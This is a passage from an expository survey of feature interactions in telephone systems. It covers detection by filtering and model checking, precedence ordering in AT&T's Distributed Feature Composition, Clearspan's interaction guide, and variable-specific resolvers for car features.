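The problem appears to have persisted. Clearspan (2020) publishes a *Service Interaction Guide* for its telephone system with a chapter for each feature, including separate chapters for Call Forwarding Always, Call Forwarding Always Secondary and Call Forwarding Busy. The supplier probably would not have written the guide if the features were independent, but it describes how they behave together and is not a record of failures.

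### What Internet telephony changed

Several of these causes come from the equipment of the old network, which Internet telephony replaced. Lennox and Schulzrinne's *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony* examines how that change would affect feature interactions.

They expected better signals to help most. An Internet phone can send a message specifying who should receive a transferred call, so the user doesn't need a sequence of hook presses and tones. Engineers can add new kinds of message without replacing existing equipment. The servers that route a call don't normally carry its sound, so they can't detect a "#" and act on it. That removes the clash with voice mail, but a card service then has to find another way to offer a new call.

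Addresses also became plentiful. In the old network, one telephone number might identify a person, a device or a line, and sometimes also who was paying. On the Internet, each member of a household can have their own address, and others for work or for a particular device. Conferences don't always need a bridge, because the network can deliver one person's voice to many listeners.

Some of these improvements caused new interactions. A server can now ring several of Bob's phones at once, connect the first to answer, and cancel the rest. This works only if a person answers first. Suppose Bob is beside one phone and has set another to forward its calls to voice mail. Voice mail answers immediately, so the server cancels the call to the phone beside Bob, and the caller never reaches him.

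A caller can also limit how long a request stays valid. One server may send expired calls to voice mail while another responds with a web page of other ways to reach Bob. The servers' timers run out at about the same moment, so which response the caller gets depends on small differences in processing time and in the servers' clocks.

Internet addresses made screening weaker because they are easy to get, so a caller whom Carol has blocked can switch to a new one. The old telephone company could also hide Alice's number from Carol and still apply Carol's block to it, because both women trusted the company with the number. Internet callers usually have no intermediary that they both trust. If Alice wants to be anonymous, she has to withhold her identity from the network altogether, and Carol's only reliable defence is to refuse all anonymous calls.

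Internet phones also changed emergency calls. The old network could keep a 911 line open until the operator hung up. An Internet phone controls its own calls, so the network can't stop it from hanging up unless the phone's software allows it.

Zave wrote that the new technology eases only one of her eight causes, the overloading of signals. Lennox and Schulzrinne list more benefits, but much of their list also concerns overloaded signals if an address counts as a signal. The bridge is an exception, since it was a shared resource. But Zave's own example of a shared resource is the voice channel to a user, which is still limited because Alice can follow only one conversation at a time.

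A study of another new design partly supports her. Kolberg and Magill checked the benchmark against TINA, an architecture that would have replaced the intelligent network with communicating software objects. Calder and colleagues report that TINA eliminated interactions caused by limited network support. According to Bredereke, forwarding loops, colliding callbacks, and the conflict between displaying and hiding a caller's number were still possible. The remaining causes were violated assumptions and conflicting goals, which better signals don't remove. At a 2011 conference on Internet telecommunications, Zave presented a paper on features that act in the middle of a call or involve several people. *About Feature Interaction* describes their interactions as the most difficult and mysterious category.

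Internet telephony allowed users to write features themselves. Lennox and Schulzrinne thought a reasonably experienced programmer could write a simple one in a few hours, perhaps without considering what else it might affect. Deregulation also opened the older networks to independent companies. Calder and colleagues expected these companies to offer many similar services and keep the details private, and wrote that nobody would then be able to keep track of even which services existed.

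## Finding interactions before release

An engineer who wants to find clashes before subscribers do has many combinations to check. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each feature can pair with n − 1 others, and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. The number of triples is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. For 100 features, that makes 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Adding one more feature creates another 100 pairs and 4,950 triples.

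One engineer checking a pair each working day would need almost 20 years for the first 4,950 pairs, and those don't cover every case. The engineer should also check each feature against a second copy of itself, because a feature can interact with itself, as Call Waiting did when Alice and Bob both had it. The two features in a pair may belong to one subscriber or to two, and screening and forwarding clash either way.

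Calder and colleagues thought there were too many scenarios for manual inspection or simple testing to cover. Researchers looked for low-effort ways to discard pairs of features, and for programs that could analyse the remaining pairs more thoroughly than a person could.

### Discarding pairs cheaply

Filtering is a quick first pass that discards combinations unlikely to interact, so that engineers can reserve time-consuming analysis for the rest. If a filter removes nine in ten of the 4,950 pairs, 495 remain, which is about two years' work at one pair a day.

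A very simple filter might need only a short description of each feature. For example, Call Forwarding, Call Forwarding on Busy, Call Waiting, Call Blocking, Voice Mail, Three-Way Calling and Originating Call Screening form 21 pairs. A filter that keeps a pair only if the same event can trigger both features would keep 11 of them. Ten come from the first five features, which all respond to an incoming call. The other is Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling, which both respond to a press of the hook.

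This rule discards Alice's screening and Bob's forwarding, because screening acts when Alice dials and forwarding acts when the call reaches Bob. An engineer who remembered that case could add a second rule to keep any pair in which one feature supplies a number that the other should check. This second rule restores the pairs that combine screening with either kind of forwarding or with Three-Way Calling. The filter then keeps 14 pairs and discards seven.

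One of the seven is Three-Way Calling with Call Blocking. Suppose Carol has blocked Bob. Alice calls Bob, puts him on hold, dials Carol and joins the two calls. Carol's phone rings because the call comes from Alice, and Carol ends up talking to Bob. Nobody will find this problem at a later stage, since the filter has removed the pair from the list. Wrongly discarding a pair is therefore worse than keeping one unnecessarily, because the discarded pair goes out to subscribers while the extra one only adds a day of analysis.

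Calder and colleagues list seven filtering methods in their table of software engineering techniques. Researchers had tried four of them in case studies and two at industrial scale, and had published no experiment on the seventh. One of the two industrial methods compares features using "interaction tables" that engineers draw up from the requirements. The other combines use case maps, which are diagrams that trace a scenario's path through the parts of a system, with LOTOS, a formal language for describing communicating processes.

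The review reports the scale of these trials but not how many pairs the filters discarded, or how many of the discarded pairs really clashed. Without the second number, readers can't tell whether a filter that removes 90% of the pairs is excellent or dangerous. Calder and colleagues considered the published evidence on software engineering techniques in general too limited to support strong conclusions.

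Filtering was nevertheless the closest thing the field had to an agreed framework. The EURESCOM P509 project designed a process that companies could add to their existing way of developing services, with filtering first, then detection, then a solution. The process did not prescribe a technique for any stage, but it required companies to change their business model. According to the review, many people in the field accepted that automated methods were suitable only for directing a thorough manual analysis.

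### A busy line as a state machine

To analyse the remaining pairs by computer, engineers have to write the features in a form that a program can process. One common form is a state machine, which consists of a set of states and a set of rules. Each rule specifies, for one state and one event, how the machine responds and which state comes next. A small machine for Bob's line might have these rules:

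| Source of the rule | State of Bob's line | Event | Response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic service | Idle | A call arrives and Bob answers | Connect the caller | Talking |
| Basic service | Talking | Another call arrives | Give the caller a busy tone | Talking |
| Call Waiting | Talking | Another call arrives | Signal Bob | Talking, with a call waiting |
| Call Forwarding on Busy | Talking | Another call arrives | Send the call to Carol | Talking |

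If Bob has only one of the two features, its rule replaces the busy-tone rule, so a second call still gets exactly one response. If he has both, two rules apply to that call.

A checking program finds an interaction by exploring the state machine from its starting state, in which Bob's line is idle. Alice calls, Bob answers, and the line moves to "talking". Dave then calls, and the program finds two rules that apply but give different responses. A machine that can respond in more than one way to the same event in the same state is non-deterministic. The program reports the non-determinism and the sequence of events that led to it, so that an engineer can repeat the sequence on a real exchange.

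The result depends on how carefully the engineer wrote the rules. If the busy-tone rule had stayed in the machine, the program would have reported non-determinism with Call Waiting alone. This would have been a false alarm, because Call Waiting is meant to replace the busy tone.

Suppose the engineers give Call Waiting priority. Dave's call then triggers only one response, and the program no longer reports anything. But the call arrived while Bob was busy, and his forwarding feature didn't forward it. Whether a checking program should report this depends on its definition of an interaction.

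### What counts as an interaction

Calder and colleagues sort the formal methods by what the engineer has to write down. In seven of the works they list, the engineer writes only properties, in 14 only behaviour (usually as some kind of state machine), and in the remaining ten both.

Given only the features' properties, a program checks whether they contradict each other. For Bob's line, one property might require the exchange to signal him about every call that arrives while he is talking, and the other to send every such call to Carol. If the engineer adds the assumption that a call can't go to two places, no exchange can satisfy all three statements. Felty and Namjoshi's tool FIX makes this check with an existing program, COSPAN. It can produce a sample scenario whether two features conflict or are compatible, and either kind of scenario can help an engineer correct a badly worded property.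 Engineers can use the method before anyone has written the features, when changes are easiest to make. However, since it doesn't examine a particular exchange, it can't detect that an exchange has combined two compatible features badly.

With methods that use behaviour alone, the engineer doesn't state what the features are for. The program checks for general signs of trouble, such as non-determinism, deadlock (every part of the system is waiting for another) or livelock (the system keeps taking steps but makes no progress). The two copies of Call ASAP that keep ringing Alice and Bob and giving up are in a livelock, which a program could find even if nobody had thought of the problem. Calder and colleagues suggest that this family of methods may therefore be better suited to finding unpredicted interactions. But it would miss Alice's forwarded call to Carol, because exactly one rule applies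 at each step and the call goes through normally. The call is wrong only because Alice's line was supposed to be unable to reach Carol.

When engineers write both, the program can apply the formal test by checking whether the combined features keep both guarantees. In *Detecting feature interactions with CÆSAR/ALDEBARAN*, Korver (1997) used a set of verification programs on a small example from Bouma and Zuidweg of the Dutch telephone company, who had described Abbreviated Dialling and Originating Call Screening in LOTOS. The features can clash if, for example, the exchange checks the short code against the list of barred numbers before it looks up the full number. Korver concluded that verification went beyond simulation and testing even for very small examples.

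The families can therefore reach different verdicts on the same features:

| Case | Properties only | Behaviour only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call Waiting and Call Forwarding on Busy, with no priority | Contradiction | Non-determinism | At least one property fails |
| The same, with priority for Call Waiting | Contradiction | No problem | The forwarding property fails |
| Alice's screening and Bob's forwarding | Contradiction | No problem | At least one property fails |
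| Two copies of Call ASAP | No problem | Livelock | A failure, if a property requires the call to go through |

The table assumes broad properties that cover every call. In the second row, a subscriber who wants Call Waiting to come first would agree with the behaviour-only verdict and regard the other two as false alarms. In the third row, the behaviour-only method misses a clash that Alice would care about. An engineer could run more than one kind of check, but would then have more reports to sort through by hand.

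### Exploring every state

A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system and tests a property along every path the system can follow. If the property fails, the checker produces a path that leads to the failure. SPIN, a widely used model checker, takes descriptions written in a language called Promela. Engineers can write the properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic and so can express "Alice's line is never connected to Carol's".

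Miller and Calder, in *A generic approach for the automatic verification of featured, parameterised systems*, explain how to use SPIN to look for interactions. An engineer starts with a property that describes one feature and holds while only that feature is present. The engineer then adds another feature, to the same phone or a different one, and runs SPIN again to check whether the property still holds. Their telephone example has nine features, including two kinds of forwarding, screening of outgoing and incoming calls, and a feature that rings back when a line becomes free. Nine features make 36 pairs, or 45 if each feature is also paired with a copy of itself.

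Each of the forty-five cases can involve a huge number of states, because a state includes the condition of every phone and every message in transit. If each phone can be in ten conditions, two phones have up to 100 joint states, four have 10,000 and eight have 100 million, even without counting messages. This growth is called state explosion. Calder and colleagues found that it affected nearly all the methods that use both properties and behaviour. Few of these methods could examine every state, so many checked only selected or incomplete behaviour.

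The number of arrangements grows too. Suppose a model has four phones. One has Originating Call Screening and one has Call Forwarding on Busy, and these may be the same phone. There are 12 ways to choose the screening subscriber and the number she bars, and 12 ways to choose the forwarding subscriber and the number he forwards to, so this pair of features has 144 arrangements. Most differ only in names. If Dave bars Bob and Carol forwards to Bob, the situation is the same as when Alice bars Carol and Bob forwards to Carol. After removing such repetitions, an engineer has only seven arrangements to check.

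*Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties* describes both kinds of growth in a case study of a basic call service with several features. To limit this growth, the researchers reduced the state spaces and used symmetry, as in the example above, to apply one result to many arrangements. They also used bisimulation, a step-by-step match between two models that lets a result for one apply to the other. Scripts ran the checks automatically. The researchers described their analysis as more extensive than others in the field. The review gives this claim some support, because it reports full model checking in only one of its ten works with both properties and behaviour, and that one used LTL and Promela.

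Treating phones as interchangeable is valid only if no feature has a special rule for a particular phone. Miller and Calder make this assumption and say that nearly all practical features satisfy it. The feature that handles 911 looks like an exception, since its rules depend on one number.

### How many telephones are enough

SPIN checks a model of fixed size, so it can miss clashes that occur only in a larger network. Call Waiting's interaction with itself, for example, involves four people, so a model with three phones would miss it. In *Detecting Feature Interactions*, Calder and Miller examine how many components such a model needs.

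An engineer can't prove that a property holds for any number of phones by checking four phones, then five, and so on, because it could still fail at the next size. The general problem is undecidable, so no single program can give the right answer for every system of this kind. Miller and Calder therefore look for a restricted class of systems in which a small check is enough.

To check a property of a few phones in a large network, researchers can keep those phones in the model and replace all the others with a single abstract phone. The abstract phone can produce any behaviour that the remaining phones could have observed from the ones it replaces. Every step of the full system then has a matching step in the small model, so if a property of the remaining phones holds on every path through the small model, it also holds in the full system, however many phones that has. A failure in the small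 model may be a false alarm, because the abstract phone may allow a path that the real phones could never take together.

The replaced phones can have features of their own, but only "safe" ones, which Miller and Calder identify by the form of their rules. A feature is safe if its rules always depend on whether the same party has it. For Ring Back When Free, that party is the subscriber who is acting, and for Call Forwarding on Busy, it is the person being called. Return When Free is the only unsafe feature of the nine, because its rules depend sometimes on whether the acting subscriber has it and sometimes on whether the person being called does.

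The same approach works outside telephony. *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email* (Calder and Miller, 2003) applies property-based checking to a client-server email system, starting from an earlier model by Hall. Calder and Miller's classification covers seven email features, including encryption, forwarding and automatic replies, all of them in the safe classes. The rules for some features, such as mail filtering, depend on a party other than the sender or recipient.

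These results greatly reduce the number of phones that engineers have to model, but someone still has to model every feature and write a property for each.

### The code of a working switch

The models in these studies leave out most of what an exchange does. Holzmann and Smith worked much closer to a commercial product, Lucent's PathStar access server. *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000) describes FeaVer, the system they used to check a significant part of PathStar's call-processing software.

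FeaVer keeps a database of the requirements for each feature and the results of the latest checks. An engineer opens it in a web browser and starts a check, which a model checker runs in the background. If the software violates a requirement, the engineer can view the failure as a chart of the messages exchanged or as a detailed trace through the source code. The trace allows a programmer to find the lines involved and confirm that the fault is in the product. With a hand-written model, someone would first have to work out whether the real exchange could fail the same way.

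Because FeaVer stores the requirements, engineers can also repeat the old checks after each change instead of relying on the old results.

Calder and colleagues say the model checker was SPIN, and they mention PathStar as an exception to the very limited experiments in most studies. PathStar is good evidence that the technique can work on commercial code, but weaker evidence about feature interaction, because a violated requirement may come from a bug in a single feature.

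### What a clean result is worth

If a checker reports no problem, that result applies only to the description it was given, and the exchange itself may behave differently. Calder and colleagues call operational systems notoriously poorly documented. Researchers often had to reconstruct a specification from an existing system or derive it from observations of one. An engineer watching a running exchange can describe only the behaviour that occurs at the time, and a rare clash may depend on behaviour the engineer didn't see.

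The level of detail in a feature's description matters too. If a description of Call Forwarding covers only the new destination, the engineer also has to specify that everything else about the call stays the same. Logicians call this the frame problem. Too much detail causes false alarms. If a description of Call Waiting requires the exchange to send its tone before it updates a billing record, a new feature that reverses the two steps would appear to break Call Waiting, even though the order doesn't matter.

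Even so, writing the descriptions was useful in itself. Several researchers who found interactions reported having to resolve ambiguities in the features. Calder and colleagues quote Hoover and Rochefort's view that initial "accidental" correctness is a major cause of interactions. One example is Call Blocking's reliance on the source address. Writing that assumption down would have given an engineer a chance to notice it before anyone added forwarding.

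It is much less clear how well the methods find clashes that nobody has described. Most published formal work was still proof of concept, tested on known interactions. That is a sensible start, since a method that can't find the clash between Call Waiting and Call Forwarding on Busy is of little use. But a researcher who has read about a clash is likely to include the relevant details in the model, while an engineer checking two unfamiliar features has no earlier description to show which details matter.

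Calder and colleagues report that several methods entered in two Feature Interaction Contests found unexpected interactions, which suggests that the methods could do more than confirm known examples. Their review does not give the entrants' scores, so it does not show which kind of method did best or how many interactions they all missed.

### The field's own verdict

Even in the 1990s, some formal methods researchers had doubts about them. In *What Use are Formal Design and Analysis Methods to Telecommunications Services?*, Calder (1998) asked whether these methods had failed, or would fail, to help engineers detect and resolve interactions. After a decade of workshops, Calder returned to the question in a review with Kolberg, Magill and Reiff-Marganiec. Formal methods seemed promising to them but had not yet delivered clear advances. Most of the software engineering processes were academic,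 and few operational systems handled interactions during calls. Their pessimistic answer was that "the problem is still unresolved and we have failed thus far".

They also compared the effort that had gone into each approach. For every paper on handling interactions during calls, there were roughly two on software engineering and four on formal methods. They noted that formal methods might therefore appear to have achieved the least for the effort, but they were equally puzzled that so few people were working on the run-time techniques if these were as promising as they seemed.

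Calder and colleagues thought the pessimistic answer was only partly right. They argued that formal work had produced new notations and tools and had greatly advanced the understanding of the problem, above all by making clear that adding a feature is non-monotonic. The telephone industry had encouraged formal methods, which was unusual outside safety-critical industries. The reviewers assumed that companies had adopted some of the results, but found this hard to confirm.

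The reply is partly fair. An engineer who understands that a new feature can invalidate an old proof will know to repeat the check. But better understanding doesn't necessarily mean fewer faults in working exchanges, and the review contains no figures on those faults. It supports the narrower conclusion that by the early 2000s engineers had programs that could find many of the known clashes in small models, and had made substantial use of them on at least one real product, PathStar.

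### When checking pairs is not enough

Most of this work compared features two at a time, but a set of features can pass every pairwise check and still fail. For example, suppose engineers raise an exchange's limit on database queries from one per call to two, so that Originating Call Screening and Area Number Calling can each make one. If a third feature also needs a query, any two of the three work together, but a call that uses all three runs out of queries.

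Engineers could check triples, but 100 features have about 33 times as many triples as pairs, and the check would still miss interactions that appear only when four features are combined. If each feature can be on or off, there are 2^100 possible combinations, or roughly 1.3 × 10^30, too many for any company to build and check separately.

Later researchers found ways to avoid checking each combination as a separate product. Apel, Speidel and colleagues describe feature interactions as a major source of failures in software product lines, which are families of products that share optional features. Their method uses "variability encoding", in which one program contains all the features and a variable for each feature records whether it is on. The checker treats these variables as unknown and checks both values only where the difference affects the program. Elsewhere, one piece of analysis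 can cover many combinations. The method can therefore find clashes among three or more features.

Engineers who use the method can write each feature's properties in a separate unit and store them with the feature, so that the properties and the feature's code enter the analysis together. Someone still has to write the properties, and the analysis won't detect an interaction that violates none of them.

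The checker also needs a description of every feature, preferably its code. A company that makes all its own features can supply these descriptions. Calder and colleagues cite a study by Kolberg and Kimbler, who thought most known methods would work for services from a single provider. When the services came from competing providers, engineers could deal with interactions only once the services were running.

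## Preventing interactions by ordering features

Besides using programs to check a given combination of features for clashes, engineers can decide in advance how features will combine, so that some clashes can't happen. The simplest way is precedence, a fixed order that determines which feature acts first or wins a conflict. For example, Call Waiting can take priority over Voice Mail when a line is busy. Coding agents use a similar order when two skills have the same name.

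Calder and colleagues list seven lines of research on architectures that restrict designers to "safe" arrangements of features. Only two had reported work at industrial scale. One was Distributed Feature Composition (DFC), which Zave designed with the British computer scientist Michael Jackson. According to *Distributed Feature Composition*, a history on Zave's website, they had the idea in December 1996 and published the original paper in 1998.

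### A call as a chain of boxes

In DFC, each feature is a separate program called a box. Boxes communicate only through signals such as "ringing", "busy" and "answered". For each call, the system builds a chain of boxes between the two phones, and every link in the chain is itself a small telephone call.

Suppose Alice calls Carol, who subscribes to Call Blocking and Voice Mail. The system connects the call like this:

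1. Alice's phone sends a setup signal with her address as the source and Carol's as the target.
2. A program called the router receives the signal and looks up the features that apply to each address. It starts with the caller's. Alice has none.
3. The router turns to Carol's features and sends the signal to whichever box comes first in the precedence order.
4. That box may deal with the call itself. If it has no reason to, it continues the call by sending a setup signal back to the router.
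5. The signal carries a history of the call so far, which the router uses to choose the next box.
6. When no boxes are left, the router connects Carol's phone, which starts to ring. The "ringing" signal travels back through every box to Alice.

The boxes stay in place during the call, and the chain can branch if someone adds another person.

Bond, Cheung and their colleagues on the AT&T team that put DFC into service set out the rules for a box in a 2005 talk, *Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*. Every box is optional. If a box has a job to do, it must be able to do it without help or any information about what is at the other end of its calls. If it has nothing to do, it must pass every signal on unchanged so that nobody can tell it is there.

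Programmers can easily break the rule about idle boxes. In one of Zave's examples, Carol is talking to Bob on an Internet phone and uses Three-Way Calling to dial Alice. Carol's phone should play a ringing tone when it receives a ringing signal. But a feature along the way discards the signal as an error, perhaps because its programmer didn't expect one during a conversation. Carol hears nothing, decides that Three-Way Calling is broken and gives up.

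If every box follows the rules, the programmer who writes Voice Mail never has to mention Call Blocking. The router's precedence order alone determines which of them acts first, and engineers can read and change that order in one place. In Zave's notation, the order is a large part of what the plus sign means.

### Call Blocking before Voice Mail

Suppose Carol has blocked Alice. When Alice calls, she hears a ringing tone even though no phone rings. Call Blocking and Voice Mail each work correctly alone, but Zave lists them among the combinations of features that can go wrong.

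If Voice Mail comes first in the chain, it has nothing to do when the call arrives and passes it on. Call Blocking finds Alice on Carol's list, stops the call and sends back "ringing". Voice Mail receives that signal and can't distinguish it from the ringing of a real phone that nobody answers. After perhaps 20 seconds it answers and prompts Alice to leave a message, which Carol will find when she checks her voice mail.

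If Call Blocking comes first, it doesn't request another box from the router when Alice calls, so Voice Mail doesn't join the chain. Alice hears ringing until she hangs up. When anyone else calls, Call Blocking passes the call on and Voice Mail works as usual. The engineer prevents the problem by specifying that Call Blocking precedes Voice Mail, and neither programmer has to change any code.

Zave takes this further with five features that subscribers should be able to combine freely. Besides Call Blocking and Voice Mail, they include Selective Call Forwarding, which forwards only certain calls, and Quiet Time, which asks callers whether the call is urgent and disconnects them if it isn't. The fifth, Parallel Ringing, rings several phones at once and reports "busy" only when every attempt has failed. She describes four faults, and the way the chain works suggests an order that prevents each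 one:

| Fault | Order that prevents it |
|---|---|
| A blocked caller leaves a message | Call Blocking before Voice Mail |
| Nobody answers a forwarded call, and the forwarding has disabled Voice Mail | Voice Mail before Selective Call Forwarding |
| Quiet Time disconnects a caller whose call the subscriber wanted forwarded | Selective Call Forwarding before Quiet Time |
| Voice Mail answers because one phone is busy, while Parallel Ringing is still ringing others | Voice Mail before Parallel Ringing |

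Five boxes can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. The first three rows fix the relative order of four boxes, and the last allows Parallel Ringing anywhere after Voice Mail, which leaves three orders. In two of them, Parallel Ringing comes before Quiet Time, so other phones may start ringing while the caller is still being asked whether the call is urgent. An engineer would probably choose the third: Call Blocking, Voice Mail, Selective Call Forwarding, Quiet Time, Parallel Ringing.

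### What an order leaves open

The engineer has assumed that Carol doesn't want messages from people she has blocked. But someone being harassed might want the messages as evidence. Zave says the line between good and bad interactions is often subjective, and using the same order for every subscriber can't suit both people.

Sometimes both orders work but give different results. Mid-Call Move lets a subscriber transfer a conversation from one phone to another. Suppose Alice is switching between Bob and Dave with Call Waiting when she moves to her mobile phone. In one order, both callers move with her, while in the other she can take only one of them, and the system either forbids the move or drops the person on hold. Someone has to choose between these behaviors before an engineer can order the boxes.

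Precedence is less useful when the features belong to different people. When Alice calls Bob, the router goes through her boxes before his, so her screening always acts before his forwarding. No precedence order can make her screening box wait for Carol's number. Zave describes a similar difficulty with a sales group. The group's feature forwards a customer to Bob, whose mobile phone is off, and his personal Voice Mail offers to take a message. Trying another salesperson would be much better, although Voice Mail is the right response when someone calls Bob himself.

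Ordering the boxes also can't help if two of them interpret the same signal differently. In another of Zave's examples, a conference server calls Alice at two o'clock, as she requested. Her Find Me feature plays an announcement asking the caller to wait while it tries to locate her. The server treats the announcement as a person answering, prompts for a PIN and hangs up before Alice can get to the phone. The chain of five boxes could have the same problem. If Voice Mail treats Quiet Time's question to the caller as an answered call, it may not offer to take a message when the caller says the call is urgent and nobody picks up.

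### DFC at AT&T

DFC went into commercial use. According to *Distributed Feature Composition*, the team started in early 1999 and had a first Internet version running within a year. The team then built the advanced features of CallVantage, AT&T's first public Internet telephone service, which had 100,000 customers. It later used DFC for AT&T's internal teleconferencing service, which carries millions of user minutes each working day.

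For CallVantage's first customer trial, the team delivered 11 features in two months, including Mid-Call Move, Voice Mail and conference calls for ten people. Bond and colleagues believed this speed was unprecedented. They also reported very few bugs in the features' code, and said most maintenance problems came from connecting to other companies' immature Internet equipment.

These are the developers' judgements of their own work, and Zave was one of the nine speakers credited on the talk. They gave no bug counts and did not compare the project with a similar one built another way. They had also reused features from earlier services and analysed interactions while designing the features, so some of the credit may belong to experience and careful design. Still, DFC carried real calls for many customers, which most methods in the field had not done.

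The architecture took a lot of computation to run. A typical call between two subscribers used about 20 boxes, so a signal could pass through many programs in a row on its way from one phone to the other. Bond and colleagues struggled with performance throughout the project, but by the time of the talk they considered it comparable to that of the alternatives.

They also had trouble persuading the industry. They called DFC "radical and unpopular", even within AT&T, because it put modularity ahead of performance and industry standards. The main standard for Internet calls, the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), didn't support the chains of full-featured servers they wanted to build. They eventually ran DFC inside a SIP Servlet container, a standard program for hosting SIP services, and a later version of the container standard adopted some of DFC's principles.

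Converting existing features to DFC can also be a large job, because a company may have to redesign them instead of just wrapping the old code in boxes. *Experience with modularity in an advanced teleconferencing service deployment* (Cheung and Smith, 2009) describes designing a teleconferencing service under an early implementation of DFC and under the SIP Servlet programming interface. The goal in both cases was modular, reusable software, but the two designs were very different.

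This approach requires someone with the authority to make every feature a box and to maintain the precedence order. AT&T had that authority over its own services. Competing suppliers would have to agree to use boxes and to follow one order, and each might want its own feature to come first.

### Writing the interactions down

Without a shared architecture, engineers can at least document how each service should behave alongside the others. *Call forwarding facilities on the fixed public telephone network* (1995) did this for call forwarding. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) prepared the report with the help of a questionnaire about existing networks.

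One part of the report covers call forwarding in combination with each of ten services, including barring of outgoing calls, call waiting, call transfer, three-party calls and display of the caller's number. Forwarding itself is one of the ten, because a forwarded call may reach a line that forwards it again. The entry for call waiting has separate parts for forwarding all calls, forwarding when the line is busy and forwarding when nobody answers. An annex lists exceptions by country and network operator, so a subscriber couldn't assume that the same two services would behave the same way everywhere.

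Clearspan's guide to its telephone system is much larger. The March 2018 edition, for Release 22, has chapters on 93 services, which form 4,278 pairs. When two services interact, the guide has an entry in both chapters. It has no entry for pairs that don't interact, so a reader who finds none can't tell whether engineers checked the pair and found no interaction or never checked it.

Many entries specify small details that a programmer might otherwise decide without telling anyone. Advice of Charge, for example, informs callers of a call's cost. If Bob forwards Alice's call and a new tariff arrives for the forwarded part, the call "ignores the new tariff information and keeps using the initial tariff information". The entry makes the behaviour predictable, though Alice might prefer to see the new rate.

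The guide also includes a rule that services that redirect calls generally take precedence over other services. Clearspan lists ten services that redirect calls, including call forwarding and voice mail, and the rule doesn't establish which of any two of them comes first. It's also unsafe to apply the rule to other pairs without checking them. For example, taken literally, it puts voice mail ahead of Selective Call Rejection, which resembles Call Blocking, so anyone who wants to know whether a rejected caller can leave a message needs to look up that pair.

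Guides like this take less work to start than a new architecture because no features have to be rewritten, but someone has to keep them up to date. Clearspan's first edition appeared in November 2011, and its chapters have been revised for every release since Release 18, according to the list of changes. A 94th service would mean 93 more pairs to consider. The edition for Release 22 contains some maintenance errors. Its introduction still describes the interactions "as of Release 20", and its list of changes contains broken cross-references. The edition also covers only two services at a time and refers customers to Clearspan's support staff for larger combinations.

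### A separate rule for each output

A precedence order ranks whole features. Bocovich and Atlee (2014) argue in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions* that this is too coarse, because all of the highest-ranked feature's actions take effect and none of the others' do. They study features in cars, where interactions can injure people. They say two braking features in the 2010 Toyota Prius interacted badly and contributed to several crashes.

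They also object to the work of choosing an order. A developer with n features may have to consider up to n! orders, which for 24 features is about 6.2 × 10^23. Choosing an order is usually easier than that figure suggests, because 24 features form only 276 pairs, and deciding which member of each pair goes first fixes the whole order, as long as the decisions aren't circular. Every new feature still needs a place in the list.

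In Bocovich and Atlee's alternative, a developer writes a small program called a resolver for each controlled variable, which is something the system can set, such as the car's acceleration or steering. Whenever conditions change, all the features react at the same time and submit their requests. The system groups the requests by variable, and each resolver turns the requests for its variable into one value or a sequence of values. A resolver doesn't need information about how many features there are or which of them made a request.

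Suppose Cruise Control requests an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared to reach the speed the driver has set. Speed Limit Control requests −1 because the car is going too fast for the road, and Headway Control requests −2 because there is a car ahead. The resolver for acceleration considers requests from the driver first, then safety features, then the rest, and takes the lowest value in the first group with a request. The driver isn't touching the pedals, so the resolver chooses −2.

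In their case study, Bocovich and Atlee examined 24 car features from an industrial partner. The features controlled only eight variables, and more than one feature controlled six of them. They therefore needed six resolvers:

| Variable | Groups, highest priority first | Choice within a group |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Driver, safety features, others | Lowest value |
| Steering | Driver, all features | Average |
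| Brake pressure | Safety features, driver, others | Highest value, or the average of the safety requests if the car is swaying too much |
| Warning chime | One group | Most urgent sound |
| Warning light | One group | Every setting in turn, strongest first |
| Cabin air flow | Air quality, temperature | Highest value |

Six rules in place of 276 pairs is a large reduction, and a developer who adds a feature that controls no new variable only has to put its requests in the right groups. The study is weaker evidence that the rules will hold up as a car gains features. Bocovich and Atlee acknowledge that other features might call for different rules. They were testing whether their language could express useful rules, and they say that for this purpose it didn't matter whether they had correctly understood how the features should work together. The language could express the rules they wanted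 for all six variables, but they had developed it on three of them, so only the other three were a fresh test.

The approach still gives some features priority over others. Cruise Control's request had no effect in the example above because a safety feature had also made one. Bocovich and Atlee point out that with steering, all the features contribute to the result, so they all "win". That is reasonable if one feature is correcting a drift to the left and another is limiting swaying. But if one feature steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average may take the car straight into it.

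Bocovich and Atlee prove that the resolvers' outputs never conflict, meaning that no two resolvers set the same variable. But the values of two different variables can still work against each other. If the driver presses the accelerator while Stability Control is applying the brakes, the first resolver follows the driver and the third follows Stability Control. Bocovich and Atlee recognise that brake pressure affects acceleration and leave such cases to later work. They also leave open a timing problem, in which cruise control and anti-lock brakes alternately raise and lower the acceleration and make the car shudder.

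In *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions* (2017), Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee extended the method to resolve linked variables together and avoid abrupt changes. They tested it on 15 car features in a simulator and reported smooth results in the scenarios they ran.

A car can brake at a rate between two requested rates, but a telephone exchange must either connect Alice to Carol or not. A resolver for the destination of a call would therefore need a rule such as "a bar beats a connection", which is again a priority. Even that rule would not protect Alice, because the method resolves only requests made at the same moment, and her screening has finished by the time Bob's forwarding requests Carol's number. To catch this, a program has to track the whole call, as some of the feature managers designed by telephone researchers could.

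## Resolving interactions during a call

Researchers used the term "feature manager" for a program that monitors features throughout a call and resolves conflicts between them. Such a program can detect, for example, when Bob's forwarding is about to connect Alice to a number she has barred. Interest in feature managers grew partly because engineers were becoming less able to resolve conflicts in advance.

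### Services from rival firms

For years, telephone companies relied on experienced designers to spot interactions before release. This worked, Reiff-Marganiec explains in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (2002), because there were few features and most came from the company that had built the exchange. Designers often added a feature by editing the exchange's code, so they could read any code it might clash with.

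After deregulation they could no longer do this with features from competing firms, which kept their code private. Kolberg and Magill warned that some services might come without any specification. Editing the exchange's own code was also becoming risky because, as Reiff-Marganiec notes, years or even decades of changes had left it fragile.

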